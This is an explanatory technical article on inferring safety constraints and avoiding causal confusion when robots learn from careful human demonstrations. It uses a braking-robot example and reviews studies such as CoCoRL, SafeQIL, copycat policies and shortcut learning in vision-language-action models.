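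Choosing between two drivers by coin toss is different from averaging their actions. If one driver passes an obstacle on the left and the other passes it on the right, averaging their steering leads straight into the obstacle.

The guarantee also depends on choosing suitable features. Suppose the only feature for the braking robot is its average clearance after stopping, which is 0.30 m for the careful demonstrator. A robot that hits the obstacle on half its runs and stops 0.60 m away on the others also averages 0.30 m. This breaks the method's assumption, because the harm from contact isn't a weighted multiple of average clearance. An engineer could use the frequency of contact as the feature instead, but then a robot that always stops 0.01 m away looks as safe as one that stops at 0.30 m. Keeping the reserve would require another feature with a threshold that someone has to choose, such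 as how often the robot stops closer than 0.30 m.

#### From defensive to aggressive traffic

Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL at a simulated four-way intersection. The constraints allowed collisions in at most 5% of steps, leaving the road in at most 10%, and speeding and driving too close in at most 20% each. "Safe" here means staying within these limits, which are much looser than anyone would set for a real car.

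In one test, CoCoRL learned constraints from demonstrations in traffic where the other drivers were defensive and kept large distances. The researchers then evaluated those constraints among aggressive drivers who kept small distances. CoCoRL's policies stayed within the limits, but an idealised imitation method, which reused the best of the demonstrators' own policies, became unsafe.

CoCoRL could adapt because it carried over limits on bad events, not driving actions, and trained a new policy in the aggressive traffic to respect those limits. The test shows that caution can transfer to different surroundings if the robot can practise there in simulation. Computer programs generated the demonstrations, and each result averages only five runs.

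Some of the safety also came from the car standing still in front of the intersection, which it did when the search found no policy within the learned limits. This tended to happen when there were few demonstrations. CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to achieve high rewards.

In another test, every demonstration turned left or right, and CoCoRL learned to drive straight on. Lindner and colleagues had restricted the features to the four kinds of bad event. If "went straight on" had also been a feature, its average would have been zero in every demonstration, and the convex hull would have ruled out going straight. Kim and colleagues argue that CoCoRL only replays earlier behaviour and so can't generalise meaningfully to new tasks. This test seems to show that it can, provided the engineer already knows which features are relevant to safety.

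### Why the method finds the unsafe set

Qadri and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, constraint inference recovers the unsafe set. Many researchers had assumed that it recovers the smaller failure set, such as the location of the obstacle. The proof uses the lemma described in the first section, which shows that an expert who avoids the failure set behaves exactly like one who avoids the unsafe set. The rest of the proof follows a single round of the alternating procedure.

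1. Train a policy with no constraint and a bonus for varied actions. Because of the bonus, it visits every state with some probability, including the unsafe ones.
2. The expert never enters the failure set, so by the lemma they never enter the unsafe set either. The expert also receives the bonus, and therefore visits every safe state with some probability.
3. Train a classifier to distinguish the policy's states from the expert's. If ρ_π(s) and ρ_E(s) are the shares of time that the policy and the expert spend in state s, the best possible classifier gives the state a score of log(ρ_π(s)/ρ_E(s)).
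4. In the unsafe set, ρ_E(s) is zero and the score is infinite. Everywhere else the score is finite. The states with an infinite score are therefore exactly the unsafe set.

For example, if the policy spends 2% of its time in a state and the expert spends 1%, the state's score is log 2, or about 0.69. A state the expert never visits has an infinite score, even if the policy spends only 0.1% of its time there.

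The second step assumes that the expert uses every safe state, but a careful demonstrator avoids some of them. In the braking example, nobody drives at 1 m/s with less than 0.55 m left, so all of those states get an infinite score, whether they are unsafe or only within the demonstrator's 0.30 m reserve. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that full coverage is hard to guarantee in practice and that demonstrating several tasks makes it easier. But more tasks won't help if the demonstrator keeps the same reserve in all of them.

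#### The experiments with two cars

Qadri and colleagues tested whether the result holds without ideal conditions by applying Kim and colleagues' method to the two simulated cars from the first section. They trained expert policies that were given the round obstacle's location, collected about 200 demonstrations with different start and goal positions, and ran five rounds of constraint inference for each car.

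The inferred regions resembled the unsafe sets that the researchers had calculated from each car's equations of motion. The region extended well beyond the obstacle for the less agile car, but nearly matched the obstacle for the agile car, which could turn away or stop almost at once. Qadri and colleagues suggest that the method seemed to find the failure set in earlier work because that work often used agile robots. They attribute the remaining errors to parts of the space that the demonstrations didn't cover.

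These experts were also trained to reach their goals without extra caution. The experiments support the claim that the inferred boundary depends on the robot's abilities, but they don't show what the method would infer from a person who leaves extra room.

### Moving the boundary to another robot

A constraint that describes one robot's unsafe set may be wrong for another robot. Suppose a second robot also moves at 1 m/s but can brake at only 1 m/s². It needs 0.50 m to stop, but the first robot's boundary is at 0.25 m.

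| What the second robot does | Braking begins at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes when it reaches the first robot's boundary | 0.25 m | hits the obstacle at about 0.7 m/s |
| Plans ahead so that it never crosses that boundary | just over 0.50 m | stops just short of the obstacle |
| Copies the demonstrator's braking point | 0.55 m | stops 0.05 m short |
| Adds the 0.30 m reserve to its own stopping distance | 0.80 m | stops 0.30 m short |

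The first row is the dangerous one, because at 0.25 m the second robot is already well inside its own unsafe set. In the second row, the robot avoids the boundary and plans using its own braking ability. It arrives at the right distance because a plan that stays outside the boundary must also avoid contact. The third row is less of a success than it looks, because the demonstrator had 0.30 m in reserve and the second robot has only 0.05 m.

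Qadri and colleagues analyse only the case where the new robot plans ahead. Their concern is excessive caution rather than collisions. If the demonstrations come from a robot that brakes at 1 m/s² and the new robot can brake at 2 m/s², the inherited boundary makes the new robot start braking at 0.50 m, although it could safely wait until 0.25 m. They show that a less agile robot can also become too cautious if it inherits the boundary of a moderately agile one. This doesn't happen in straight-line braking, as the second row shows. In some cases no policy can do the task within the inherited boundary.

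The paper proposes two remedies but tests neither. One is to collect demonstrations on robots with different abilities and keep only the states that every inferred constraint forbids, which should approximate the failure set. In the braking example, this would leave the unsafe set of whichever robot brakes best, so it would work well only if one of the robots could stop almost instantly. Slow demonstrations would provide the same information with less effort. At 0.1 m/s, the first robot stops within 3 mm, so its unsafe set is practically the obstacle itself.

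The other remedy is to express the constraint in features that don't depend on the robot's dynamics. For example, if the constraint is "Stop at least 0.30 m short of the obstacle", any robot can work out from its own brakes when to start braking. The last row of the table follows this rule. This assumes that 0.30 m is also the right margin for the second robot, which depends on why the demonstrator kept it.

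### Requirement, habit or preference

Three hypothetical demonstrators all brake at 0.55 m in the original recordings. The first wants to stay at least 0.30 m from everything. The second allows an extra 0.30 seconds for slow reactions. The third allows for a floor so slippery that the brakes deliver only 45% of their usual deceleration. The table shows where each would brake in other conditions.

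| Conditions | Fixed distance | Fixed time | Slippery floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 1 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s² | 0.55 m | 0.55 m | 0.55 m |
| Slower: 0.5 m/s | 0.36 m | 0.21 m | 0.14 m |
| Faster: 2 m/s | 1.30 m | 1.60 m | 2.20 m |
| Weaker brakes: 1 m/s² | 0.80 m | 0.80 m | 1.10 m |

A few demonstrations at 2 m/s would therefore distinguish these three explanations. Demonstrations with weaker brakes would identify the third demonstrator but would not separate the first two.

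Even if we know the form of the reserve, we don't know whether the robot may ever give it up. It could be a requirement that holds regardless of the task, a preference that the demonstrator would trade for something else, or a habit with no current purpose. The difference matters when the robot has to stop 0.10 m from a charger to dock. The robot should refuse if the 0.30 m distance is a requirement, but if it is a preference or a habit, refusing prevents the robot from docking without improving safety.

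The recording alone isn't enough to tell whether the demonstrator prefers to keep a distance or is required to. Suppose stopping x metres away reduces task value by p·x, and being close causes discomfort of 0.09/x. A demonstrator who minimizes the lost value plus the discomfort stops at x = √(0.09/p). With p = 1, they stop at 0.30 m, the same distance as someone who must never go closer than 0.30 m. If the task changes so that p = 4, the demonstrator with the preference stops at 0.15 m, while the one with the requirement stays at 0.30 m.

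Demonstrations therefore reveal the difference only if keeping the reserve is a serious disadvantage in some tasks. This is another reason to use several tasks, beyond the one Kim and colleagues give, and it requires choosing them deliberately. Ten tasks with plenty of room around every obstacle would not show whether the demonstrator would give up any of the 0.30 m. A habit is harder to detect, since someone who always stops at 0.30 m without thinking may do so even when it is a disadvantage, just as a person with a requirement would. The practical solution is to ask demonstrators why they stop at that distance.

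Some methods assume that the demonstrator was maximising a known reward, so they attribute any reward the demonstrator passed up to a constraint. They therefore treat every preference and habit as a constraint. With optimal demonstrations, Lindner and colleagues can sort policies into certainly safe, certainly unsafe and uncertain. Without the assumption of optimality, they can no longer prove that any policy outside the convex hull is unsafe. Stopping at 0.15 m would then count as uncertain, which seems right. They suggest using the uncertain policies as a starting point for active learning, in which the system selects the next question for the demonstrator.

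### Ranking demonstrations by how bad they are

People can also supply the missing information by judging runs that a careful demonstrator would never produce. In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) ask a person to sort demonstrations into groups, such as good, bad and very bad, and to estimate the size of the gaps between them. The "margin" in the title is a gap between scores, not a physical distance.

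Their method starts from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choices between two options. If runs i and j have average rewards per step of Rᵢ and Rⱼ, the probability that the person prefers run i is

e^(βRᵢ) / (e^(βRᵢ) + e^(βRⱼ)),

where β controls how consistently people choose the better run. This model captures which run is better but not by how much. Papadimitriou and Brown therefore subtract a number m from βRᵢ for the preferred run. With β = 1 and a reward gap of 2, the original model gives a probability of 88%. With m = 2, the same gap gives only 50%, so fitting the person's ranking requires a larger gap. They adjust the values of m until the gaps between the groups have roughly the proportions that the person specified.

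For each feature, the method infers whether it is a constraint and how large its penalty is. It repeatedly changes one of these guesses and checks how well the new set explains the rankings. It always keeps a change that improves the fit and sometimes keeps one that worsens it, so that it can explore other explanations. It doesn't need to train a new policy, whereas the alternating procedure trains one in every round.

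In a simulated navigation task, the penalty was 10 points for entering an orange region and 100 for entering a red one. With 60 demonstrations in each of three groups, the method identified both regions as constraints, and the information about the gaps brought its penalty estimates closer to the true values. In two other simulations, it had to find a line beyond which a running robot incurred a penalty. Its mean squared errors were 0.07 and 0.20, compared with about 70 and 103 for an earlier method that alternates between policies and constraints. The earlier method also took about six times as long.

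The comparison gives the new method an advantage. It had 100 good and 100 bad demonstrations for each robot, while the earlier method had 200 that were all labelled good, even though some violated the constraint. A boundary is much easier to find with labelled runs on both sides of it. The demonstrations also came from trained policies, and the stated gaps matched the true rewards, so we don't know how accurately people would judge those gaps.

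For the braking robot, an engineer could record runs against a foam block that end 0.30 m away, 0.15 m away and in contact. If the demonstrator puts the first two in the same group and contact in a much worse one, stopping 0.30 m away was probably not a requirement. Careful demonstrations alone could not show this, however many there were. But the result is still a penalty, which a high enough task reward can outweigh. For anything the robot must never do, the engineer should turn the penalty into a hard limit.

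### Penalising unfamiliar states

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents SafeQIL, which trains a policy with a known task reward without trying to recover the constraint. It treats states as less safe the less they resemble the demonstrations.

They developed it to address a problem with methods that judge whole runs. Such a method may estimate the probability that each step is safe and multiply the results. A run with 20 steps at 0.99 and one at 0.10 then scores about 0.08, so a single unfamiliar step can make the whole run look unsafe. The robot may become too cautious to leave the demonstrated path, or have no incentive to return once it has left. Conversely, a large reward can make a run attractive even when several of its steps have only about an even chance of being safe.

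SafeQIL judges each step separately. A classifier estimates the probability I(s) that state s belongs with the demonstrated ones, and the reward for the step is

I(s) × task reward + (1 − I(s)) × safety penalty.

With a task reward of 1 and a penalty of −1, the robot receives 0.8 in a familiar state with I = 0.9 and −0.6 in an unfamiliar state with I = 0.2. A robot in an unfamiliar state can therefore still improve its total reward by returning to familiar states.

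Training also adds a loss when the network's value estimate for an unfamiliar state exceeds the estimate for the most similar demonstrated state. If the unfamiliar state is estimated at 8 and the demonstrated one at 6, the added loss is (8 − 6)² = 4. An estimate of 5 for the unfamiliar state adds no loss. Papadopoulos and Vouros prove that such a ceiling holds when the classifier outputs only yes or no. They add the loss because the ceiling isn't guaranteed when the classifier outputs probabilities.

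The comparison has to include speed as well as position. If it uses only position, the closest match for driving at 1 m/s with 0.30 m left is standing still at 0.30 m, where the demonstrator finished successfully, so the ceiling comes out far too high.

SafeQIL would teach the braking robot to stay out of the demonstrator's reserve and, if something pushed it in, to get out again. However, the method penalises states for being unfamiliar, regardless of why the demonstrator avoided them, so the robot would learn to avoid stopping at 0.15 m even if the demonstrator would have been happy to stop there.

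## How a robot learns a correlate of caution instead of its reason

Cloning and constraint inference both go wrong if the robot connects the demonstrator's caution with the wrong feature of the recording. A policy that brakes at the strip of tape from the first section stops working if someone moves the tape. Other correlates appear only because the demonstrator is already being careful, and a policy that relies on one can fail even in the room where the demonstrator made the recordings.

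### The brake light

de Haan and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary car. Two policies with identical networks learn from the same recorded driving, but one sees the road and the dashboard, while the other sees the images with the dashboard masked. A light on the dashboard comes on as soon as the driver brakes. Both policies fit the recordings well, but only the one without the dashboard drives well on the road. The other has learned to brake when the light is on.

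Suppose the braking robot has the same light and a camera that records ten frames per second. Each recorded run has 45 frames of driving at 1 m/s, followed by 5 frames of braking.

1. In frame 46, the obstacle is 0.55 m away and the light is off. The demonstrator brakes.
2. In frames 47 to 50, the light is on because the demonstrator is braking, and the demonstrator keeps braking.
3. A policy that brakes whenever the light is on therefore matches the demonstrator in 49 of the 50 frames.
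4. When this policy drives the robot, it reaches 0.55 m with the light off and doesn't brake. The light stays off, and the robot hits the obstacle at 1 m/s.

A policy that responds to the obstacle can score worse on the recordings. If it brakes two frames too early, it matches the demonstrator in only 48 of the 50 frames, even though the robot stops safely, 0.50 m short of the obstacle. An engineer who chooses the policy with fewer errors will choose the one that crashes. Testing on more recordings from the same demonstrator won't help, because the light follows the braking in those too.

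Training pushes the policy somewhat toward using the obstacle, because nothing else explains the action in frame 46. That frame is the only one that matters for starting to brake, but it makes up just 2% of the data.

### Why the light and the braking go together

de Haan and colleagues describe the causal structure in terms of two consecutive moments. The state and action at the first moment influence everything the robot observes at the second. Only some of what it observes then influences the demonstrator's next action.

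In the example, the obstacle was close a moment ago, so it is still close now, and the demonstrator brakes because of it. The demonstrator also braked a moment ago, so the light is on now. The light doesn't affect the demonstrator, but it coincides with the current braking because both depend on the previous moment. The previous state and action are a *confounder*, a common cause that makes two things correlated when neither causes the other.

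Once the policy is in control, the brake light depends on the policy's own previous action, so it signals an obstacle only if the policy has already braked for one. But a close obstacle is still a reason to brake, no matter who is driving.

Two probabilities express the difference. P(brake | light on) is the probability that the demonstrator is braking in frames where the light is on, which is 100% in the recordings. P(brake | do(light on)) is the probability that they would brake if someone switched the light on by hand, which wouldn't change their behaviour. Behaviour cloning estimates the first probability, but a robot that acts for itself needs the second. De Haan and colleagues prove, under some assumptions, that a model can estimate every probability of the second kind correctly only if it has identified the true causes.

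A feature that correlates more strongly with an expert's action is not necessarily its cause. In MountainCar, a simulated task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, de Haan and colleagues measured how much information each input gave about the expert's action. The two real causes provided 0.377 and 0.707 bits, and a correlate the researchers had added provided 0.654. A standard statistical test checks whether a feature still helps to predict the action once the previous state and action are known. Under this test, all three figures fell below 0.03 bits, with the correlate's the highest, so none of the three would have counted as a cause. The test fails because the previous state and action already determine the car's current position and speed, so these add no new information.

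### What happened when policies could see the previous action

The expert's previous action stood in for the brake light in five tasks that de Haan and colleagues tested: MountainCar, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In MountainCar and Hopper, one policy received the previous action as an extra number, while a comparison policy received random noise instead. In the games, a symbol for the previous action appeared on the screen for only one of the two policies. Both policies used the same demonstrations and network design.

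All the policies had almost no error on demonstrations held back from training. When the policies performed the task themselves, the comparison policies approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew. Policies given the previous action as input either needed many more demonstrations to do as well or never did. In Pong, the policy with the extra symbol had lower error on the held-out demonstrations but scored worse in the game.

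These experiments show that a correlate can ruin a policy without raising its error on recordings. They don't show how often this happens, because the researchers added the correlate deliberately. For more natural evidence, de Haan and colleagues turned to a driving experiment from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019). The policies learned from the built-in driver of the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Only one of the two versions received the car's past positions as input. If a car got stuck or stopped for 30 seconds, the built-in driver rescued it.

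| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out driving (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Average distance between rescues | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Rescues per 100 m | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions per 100 m | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

Perplexity here is the negative log-likelihood of the expert's actions. If the logarithm is natural, the policy with history typically gave the expert's choice a probability of about 43%, compared with 37% for the policy without history. The policy with history predicted the expert better but had nearly twice as many collisions.

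de Haan and colleagues call these results strong evidence of causal confusion in realistic settings. The pattern fits, but the ranges for collisions overlap widely, and nobody tested which feature the policy with history relied on. There is also another possible explanation. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) points out that every extra input makes the training data sparser, so a car is more likely to end up in a combination of inputs it has rarely seen. A policy could then drive worse with more information even if it hadn't mistaken a correlate for a cause.

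### Copycats and cars that stay stopped

Even without an indicator light, a policy can tell what the demonstrator just did, because two consecutive camera frames show whether the car is slowing down. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a car waiting at a red light. The recorded actions are brake, brake, brake, and then throttle, throttle, throttle. A policy that repeats the previous action gets every action right except the first throttle, but on the road it never starts moving.

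They call this the *copycat problem* and expect it under two conditions: the expert's actions change slowly, and the observations reveal the previous action. Both are common in robotics. (Some researchers use "copycat problem" and "causal confusion" as synonyms, as in *BPP* (2026), while *Workspace Models* (2026) treats them as separate faults. Here the copycat problem is the form of causal confusion in which the correlate is the previous action.)

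Wen and colleagues tested this on six simulated robots. They trained cloned policies that saw two consecutive observations, then measured how accurately a small network could predict each policy's next action from its previous nine. The cloned policies were more predictable than the experts in all six tasks. On the humanoid, the mean squared prediction error was 0.693 for the expert and 0.018 for the clone. A two-legged walker fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent. Some policies for a running robot never moved from their starting position.

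The more predictable a policy was compared with its expert, the less reward it tended to earn. This relationship is weaker evidence than the falls themselves, because a robot that fails to start will repeat the same action, so its predictability could be partly a result of the failure.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) had already identified a similar fault, which they called the *inertia problem*, in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. Their policy drove a simulated car using a camera image and the car's speed. In the training data, a stationary car almost always stays still in the next frame. At ten frames per second, a 20-second wait at a traffic light provides about 200 examples of staying still and one of setting off. The policy learns to associate low speed with not accelerating, so it stops too often and has trouble starting again.

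Inertia can look like caution because a stationary car doesn't run into anything. But the copying rule that keeps a stopped car stopped would also keep a moving car moving towards an obstacle. In *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021) therefore counted inertia failures together with collisions. They defined an inertia failure as a drive in which the car had almost no speed for at least 15 seconds before time ran out. They warn that the two failures trade off, because a policy that uses more throttle to avoid getting stuck is more likely to hit another car. A low collision rate on its own could mean only that the car was stationary for much of the time.

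### Do current robots still copy their last action?

Most of these experiments are from 2019 to 2021, and robot policies have changed since then. One response has been to remove the history. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) says that the vast majority of imitation policies have no memory or see only one or two frames, and attributes this to causal confusion. *BPP* also reports that most high-performing policies use only the current observation.

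Leaving out the history removes a correlate the policy could rely on, but it also removes part of the real reason for braking. A single image of the obstacle shows how far away it is but not how fast the robot is approaching. Without a separate speed reading, the policy can't work out the stopping distance, so it can't learn to keep a margin beyond it.

Policies that do use long histories may now have the opposite problem. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared older regression policies, which output one predicted action, with diffusion policies, which refine random noise into a sequence of actions. They trained a small network to predict each action from the one before, then divided its error on the expert's actions by its error on the policy's actions. A ratio above 1 means the policy is more repetitive than the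 expert.

On three simulated manipulation tasks, the regression policies' actions depended on earlier actions more than the expert's did (ratios above 1), as expected from the copycat problem. The diffusion policies' actions depended on earlier ones less than the expert's did (ratios far below 1), so simple copying can't explain why these policies performed worse with a long history than with a short one.

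Being trained by imitation therefore doesn't by itself mean that a modern policy has the copycat problem. But a ratio below 1 doesn't rule out reliance on other correlates. *BPP* notes that long observation sequences contain many irrelevant patterns besides past actions. In driving, *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) still calls reliance on unintended shortcuts a significant challenge, though it uses "copycat" for any such shortcut.

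### Shortcuts in generalist policies

The strongest recent evidence concerns correlates within a single image. Researchers call a policy's reliance on them *shortcut learning*. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, which combines many separately collected datasets into over a million robot recordings. In a simulator, they told three of these policies to put a spoon on a towel, but all three consistently went for a Coke can instead. The spoon task comes from one dataset, and picking up the can appears only in another.

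The researchers reproduced the fault on a real arm with π₀, a vision-language-action model. In the recordings used to fine-tune it, each of two camera viewpoints always appeared with its own object and instruction. When they swapped the pairings, π₀ succeeded in only 20% of trials. Its shortcut score, a human rating of how much it did the task that matched the viewpoint, was 0.6. The score fell to zero after they added recordings of a third object from both viewpoints, which supports their explanation that the pairing caused the fault.

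Xing and colleagues trace the problem to the structure of the data. Each dataset in the collection has little variety, because a laboratory tends to keep its cameras, furniture and tasks the same. The datasets also overlap very little, which the researchers call *fragmentation*. A background can then reveal which laboratory made a recording, and therefore which tasks are likely.

They calculate the effect for two datasets of equal size that share neither viewpoints nor object positions. Within each dataset, viewpoint and position are independent. Across the combined data, the normalised mutual information between them, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if each fully determines the other, is

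4 / (C + 4),

where C is the sum of the entropies (the variety, in bits) of the viewpoints and positions in both datasets. If each dataset has one viewpoint and one position, C is 0 and the result is 1, so the viewpoint gives the position away completely. With four equally common viewpoints and four equally common positions in each dataset, C is 8 and the result is one third.

More variety weakens the link, but the viewpoint still reveals which dataset an image came from. Only overlap between the datasets can remove that clue. Variety can even make the problem worse if each task has its own viewpoint. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 in this way, one model's success on new combinations of task and viewpoint dropped to zero.

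However, the training data don't fully determine whether a robot learns a shortcut. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several vision-language-action models on the same two simulated tasks, giving each task its own viewpoint, and then swapped the viewpoints. They counted a run as a shortcut if the gripper first closed nearer to the wrong bowl. SmolVLA, one of the smaller models, took no shortcuts. When the researchers replaced the pretrained vision-language model inside it, the shortcut rate depended on the replacement. The replacement with the best average score on general benchmarks still produced a policy that often took shortcuts and rarely succeeded.

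To find where the shortcut enters, the researchers blocked the part of the network that produces actions from reading one kind of input at one layer. Visual information shifted the action towards the wrong task in the early layers. In the more robust models, the instruction shifted it back in later layers, but in the others this correction was weak or went in the wrong direction. An engineer therefore can't tell from a dataset alone how strongly a given model will rely on a correlate, or from a model's size and general ability whether it will resist one.

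*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) also describes policies that perform the task associated with the camera view instead of the commanded one. All this evidence is about *which* task the robot attempts. A correlate could also determine how carefully the robot does the right task, since the same mechanism would apply, but this is an inference. Suppose a combined dataset includes slow, careful driving around patients in a hospital and fast driving in an empty warehouse. A policy could learn to drive slowly on pale hospital flooring, and it would then drive fast in a warehouse full of people.

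### When the reason is missing from the recording

In the examples so far, the robot could observe the real reason but relied on something else. Sometimes the recording doesn't contain the reason at all. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, distinguish information that only the expert has from disturbances that neither the expert nor the robot observes. They write the recorded action as

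a = π_E(s, u) + ε,

where s is the state that the robot can observe, u is what only the expert knows and ε is the hidden disturbance.

Suppose a demonstrator brakes earlier because someone has told them the floor is wet, but the robot's camera can't see the water. A policy trained on both wet and dry days has to compromise and brake too late on wet floors, unless it finds a substitute for the missing information, such as a mop bucket in the corner. It would then brake early whenever it sees one. The supervisors in HG-DAgger also respond to things that the robot's sensors may not register.

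The disturbance ε causes a different error. If the demonstrator's joystick sometimes sticks for half a second, the recording contains braking that nobody intended. The start of this braking is visible in the history, so a policy that uses history learns to continue it as if it were deliberate. Shao and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, the part of the disturbance that is predictable from the history becomes a bias in the cloned policy. They can remove this bias under further assumptions, but the expert's private information remains unidentifiable.

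*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) gives two simulated examples of the physical consequences. In the first, a four-legged robot has to find its way through a windy maze. It can't observe which way its body is facing, but it has a compass that the wind disturbs. Ordinary cloning methods treat the wind's effect on the compass as part of the robot's heading, so their policies steer the robot into walls when the wind changes direction. In the second, a humanoid uses a vibration reading to judge its speed, and it stumbles or overcorrects when a tremor affecting the reading changes direction.

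### Four correlates of careful handling

Based on these mechanisms, the table lists four correlates to look for in recordings of careful people. It separates what experiments have demonstrated from what is inferred.

| Correlate | Why it accompanies care | Possible result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow motion | people slow down before a delicate step and stay slow during it | the robot stays stopped, or is careful only if it already happens to be slow | demonstrated for cars that stay stopped in simulation; otherwise inferred |
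| Floor marking | it lies where the demonstrator usually brakes | the robot brakes at the marking, wherever the obstacle is | inferred; viewpoints have had a comparable effect on the choice of task |
| Usual route | the demonstrator always goes around the same hazard | the robot follows the route after the hazard has moved onto it | inferred |
| Fragile-looking object | people handle glasses gently | the robot is gentle with a plastic cup that looks like glass and rough with a fragile box | inferred |

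Slow motion deserves the most attention because robots commonly measure their own speed. In the braking robot's recordings, the speed drops below 1 m/s only after the demonstrator has begun to brake. Like the brake light, the rule "brake when the speed is below 1 m/s" therefore matches 49 of the 50 frames but never starts the braking. Yet the robot needs its speed to calculate the stopping distance, so speed can be a correlate or part of the real reason, depending on how the policy uses it.

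*Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) explains that a network may adopt a shortcut that is easier to learn than the cause, even if the cause predicts the action better. A bright strip of floor tape at a fixed position is easier to learn than the braking distance, v²/2a, plus a reserve.

Earlier studies cited by Gerigk and colleagues give some indirect support for the usual route. Those studies found features associated with memorised trajectories inside robot policies, and Gerigk and colleagues suggest that a model may combine movements it has associated with particular views. Such a policy could pass every hazard at the demonstrator's distance as long as the hazards didn't move. Because the clearance would come from the memorised path, an engineer couldn't tell from measuring it whether the robot had detected the hazard.

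The closest evidence for the case of the fragile-looking object is Liu and colleagues' retrained policy, which usually held still when a particular box was in view. They created that connection deliberately, but a similar one can form unintentionally in ordinary demonstrations, because looking like glass and breaking easily nearly always occur together. The demonstrator may also have been gentle for another reason, such as hot tea in the cup, in which case even a correct judgement of fragility would only be a correlate of that reason.

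### Correlates that come from takeovers

The act of taking over leaves its own traces in the data, and these traces will be missing when the robot works alone.

During a hand-over, the robot often jolts or pauses as the person grabs the controls, and a careful correction follows. A policy that sees a short history could learn that braking comes after a jolt. Without a supervisor there is no jolt, so the policy would have no cue to brake. This is an inference, but two observations make it plausible. Policies can copy hand-over behaviour, since the humanoid in *ROVE* often hesitated as its operators had. Wang and colleagues anticipated a related problem when they added random disturbances to the expert's driving, so they deleted the disturbed actions and the next seven frames from the training data to keep the policy from imitating them.

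The brake-light problem also occurs in corrections. In the braking episode from the section on training signals, the supervisor's correction covers steps 7 to 10. A brake light would be off at the start of step 7 and on for the other three steps, so step 7 is the only example in the correction that contradicts the rule "brake when the light is on". Some training methods discard the first moments of every takeover to remove clumsy movements, which would leave only examples that support the rule. This follows from the step counts in the example, but no experiment here has measured the effect of discarding those moments.

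The record of who is in control can be just as misleading. Engineers need it in the log, but if the policy also receives it as input, the record predicts careful actions perfectly in the training data and then always reads "robot" when the robot works alone. A network that learns to predict takeovers could go wrong in the same way if its input reveals whether the person already has control. It can predict that nothing will change and be right at nine of the episode's ten steps, missing only step 7, when the takeover begins. Both faults are inferred from the copycat mechanism.

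A robot can also learn to associate caution with the sight of its supervisor, who may lean forward or reach for the controller in view of the robot's camera just before taking over. The agent in *Parenting* occasionally failed once the visible signs of its supervisor were gone, but the idea that a robot might respond to a reaching hand is an inference.

Finally, the robot's earlier mistakes can become a correlate of danger. Suppose an early policy weaves whenever it gets close to an obstacle, and the supervisor takes over each time. A network trained to recognise danger from these takeovers could learn to detect the weaving. If the policy later learns to drive straight but still approaches obstacles too fast, the network detects no weaving and gives no warning. This case is also inferred. The failure would be hard to notice because the alarms would stop just as the robot's driving began to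 look better.

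## Reducing causal confusion

If engineers know that a policy might learn to brake at a strip of tape, they can remove the tape before recording. Most correlates are harder to deal with, because nobody has noticed them or because they may carry information the robot needs, such as its speed. Engineers then have to find out what the demonstrator was responding to, and the available methods differ mainly in how much human effort they require.

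### Choosing among possible causes

de Haan and colleagues train a policy for every possible set of causes, then use a small amount of new evidence to choose one.

Suppose the braking robot has four inputs: its distance from the obstacle, its speed, whether it is at the tape, and whether its brake light is on. Each input either influences the demonstrator or doesn't, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of causes. A list G of ones and zeros can represent each set, with G = (1, 1, 0, 0) meaning distance and speed only. With 30 inputs there would be over a billion sets, so a single network learns all the policies. It receives

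[X ⊙ G, G],

where X is the observation and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. If X is (0.55, 1, 1, 0), the network receives (0.55, 1, 0, 0) followed by (1, 1, 0, 0). The second list lets the network distinguish an input that it can't see from one whose value is zero. During training, G varies at random, and the network learns to predict the demonstrator's action from whichever inputs remain.

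If an expert is available, the choice among the policies works as follows.

1. Run the robot using a random mixture of the policies and log the states it reaches.
2. Keep the states where the policies disagree most.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in those states.
4. Pick a set of causes, measure how well its policy matches the expert's answers, and adjust a weight for each input. Later picks favour inputs with high weights.
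5. Repeat step 4 many times and keep the most probable set.

Step 2 is what saves the expert's time. On the recorded runs, the tape policy and the distance policy brake at the same moment, so asking about those states reveals nothing. If the robot is 0.40 m from the obstacle with no tape on the floor, a single answer rules out the tape policy. (Anyone who reimplements step 4 should check its sign. The published pseudocode fits the weights to the policy's error, which would favour the worst set unless the error has a minus sign.)

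Without an expert, the algorithm can run each chosen policy for an episode and use the total reward instead of the expert's answers. During these episodes, policies that rely on the wrong inputs control the robot. The brake-light policy would drive into the obstacle, so trial runs for a safety problem should use a simulator or a foam block as the obstacle.

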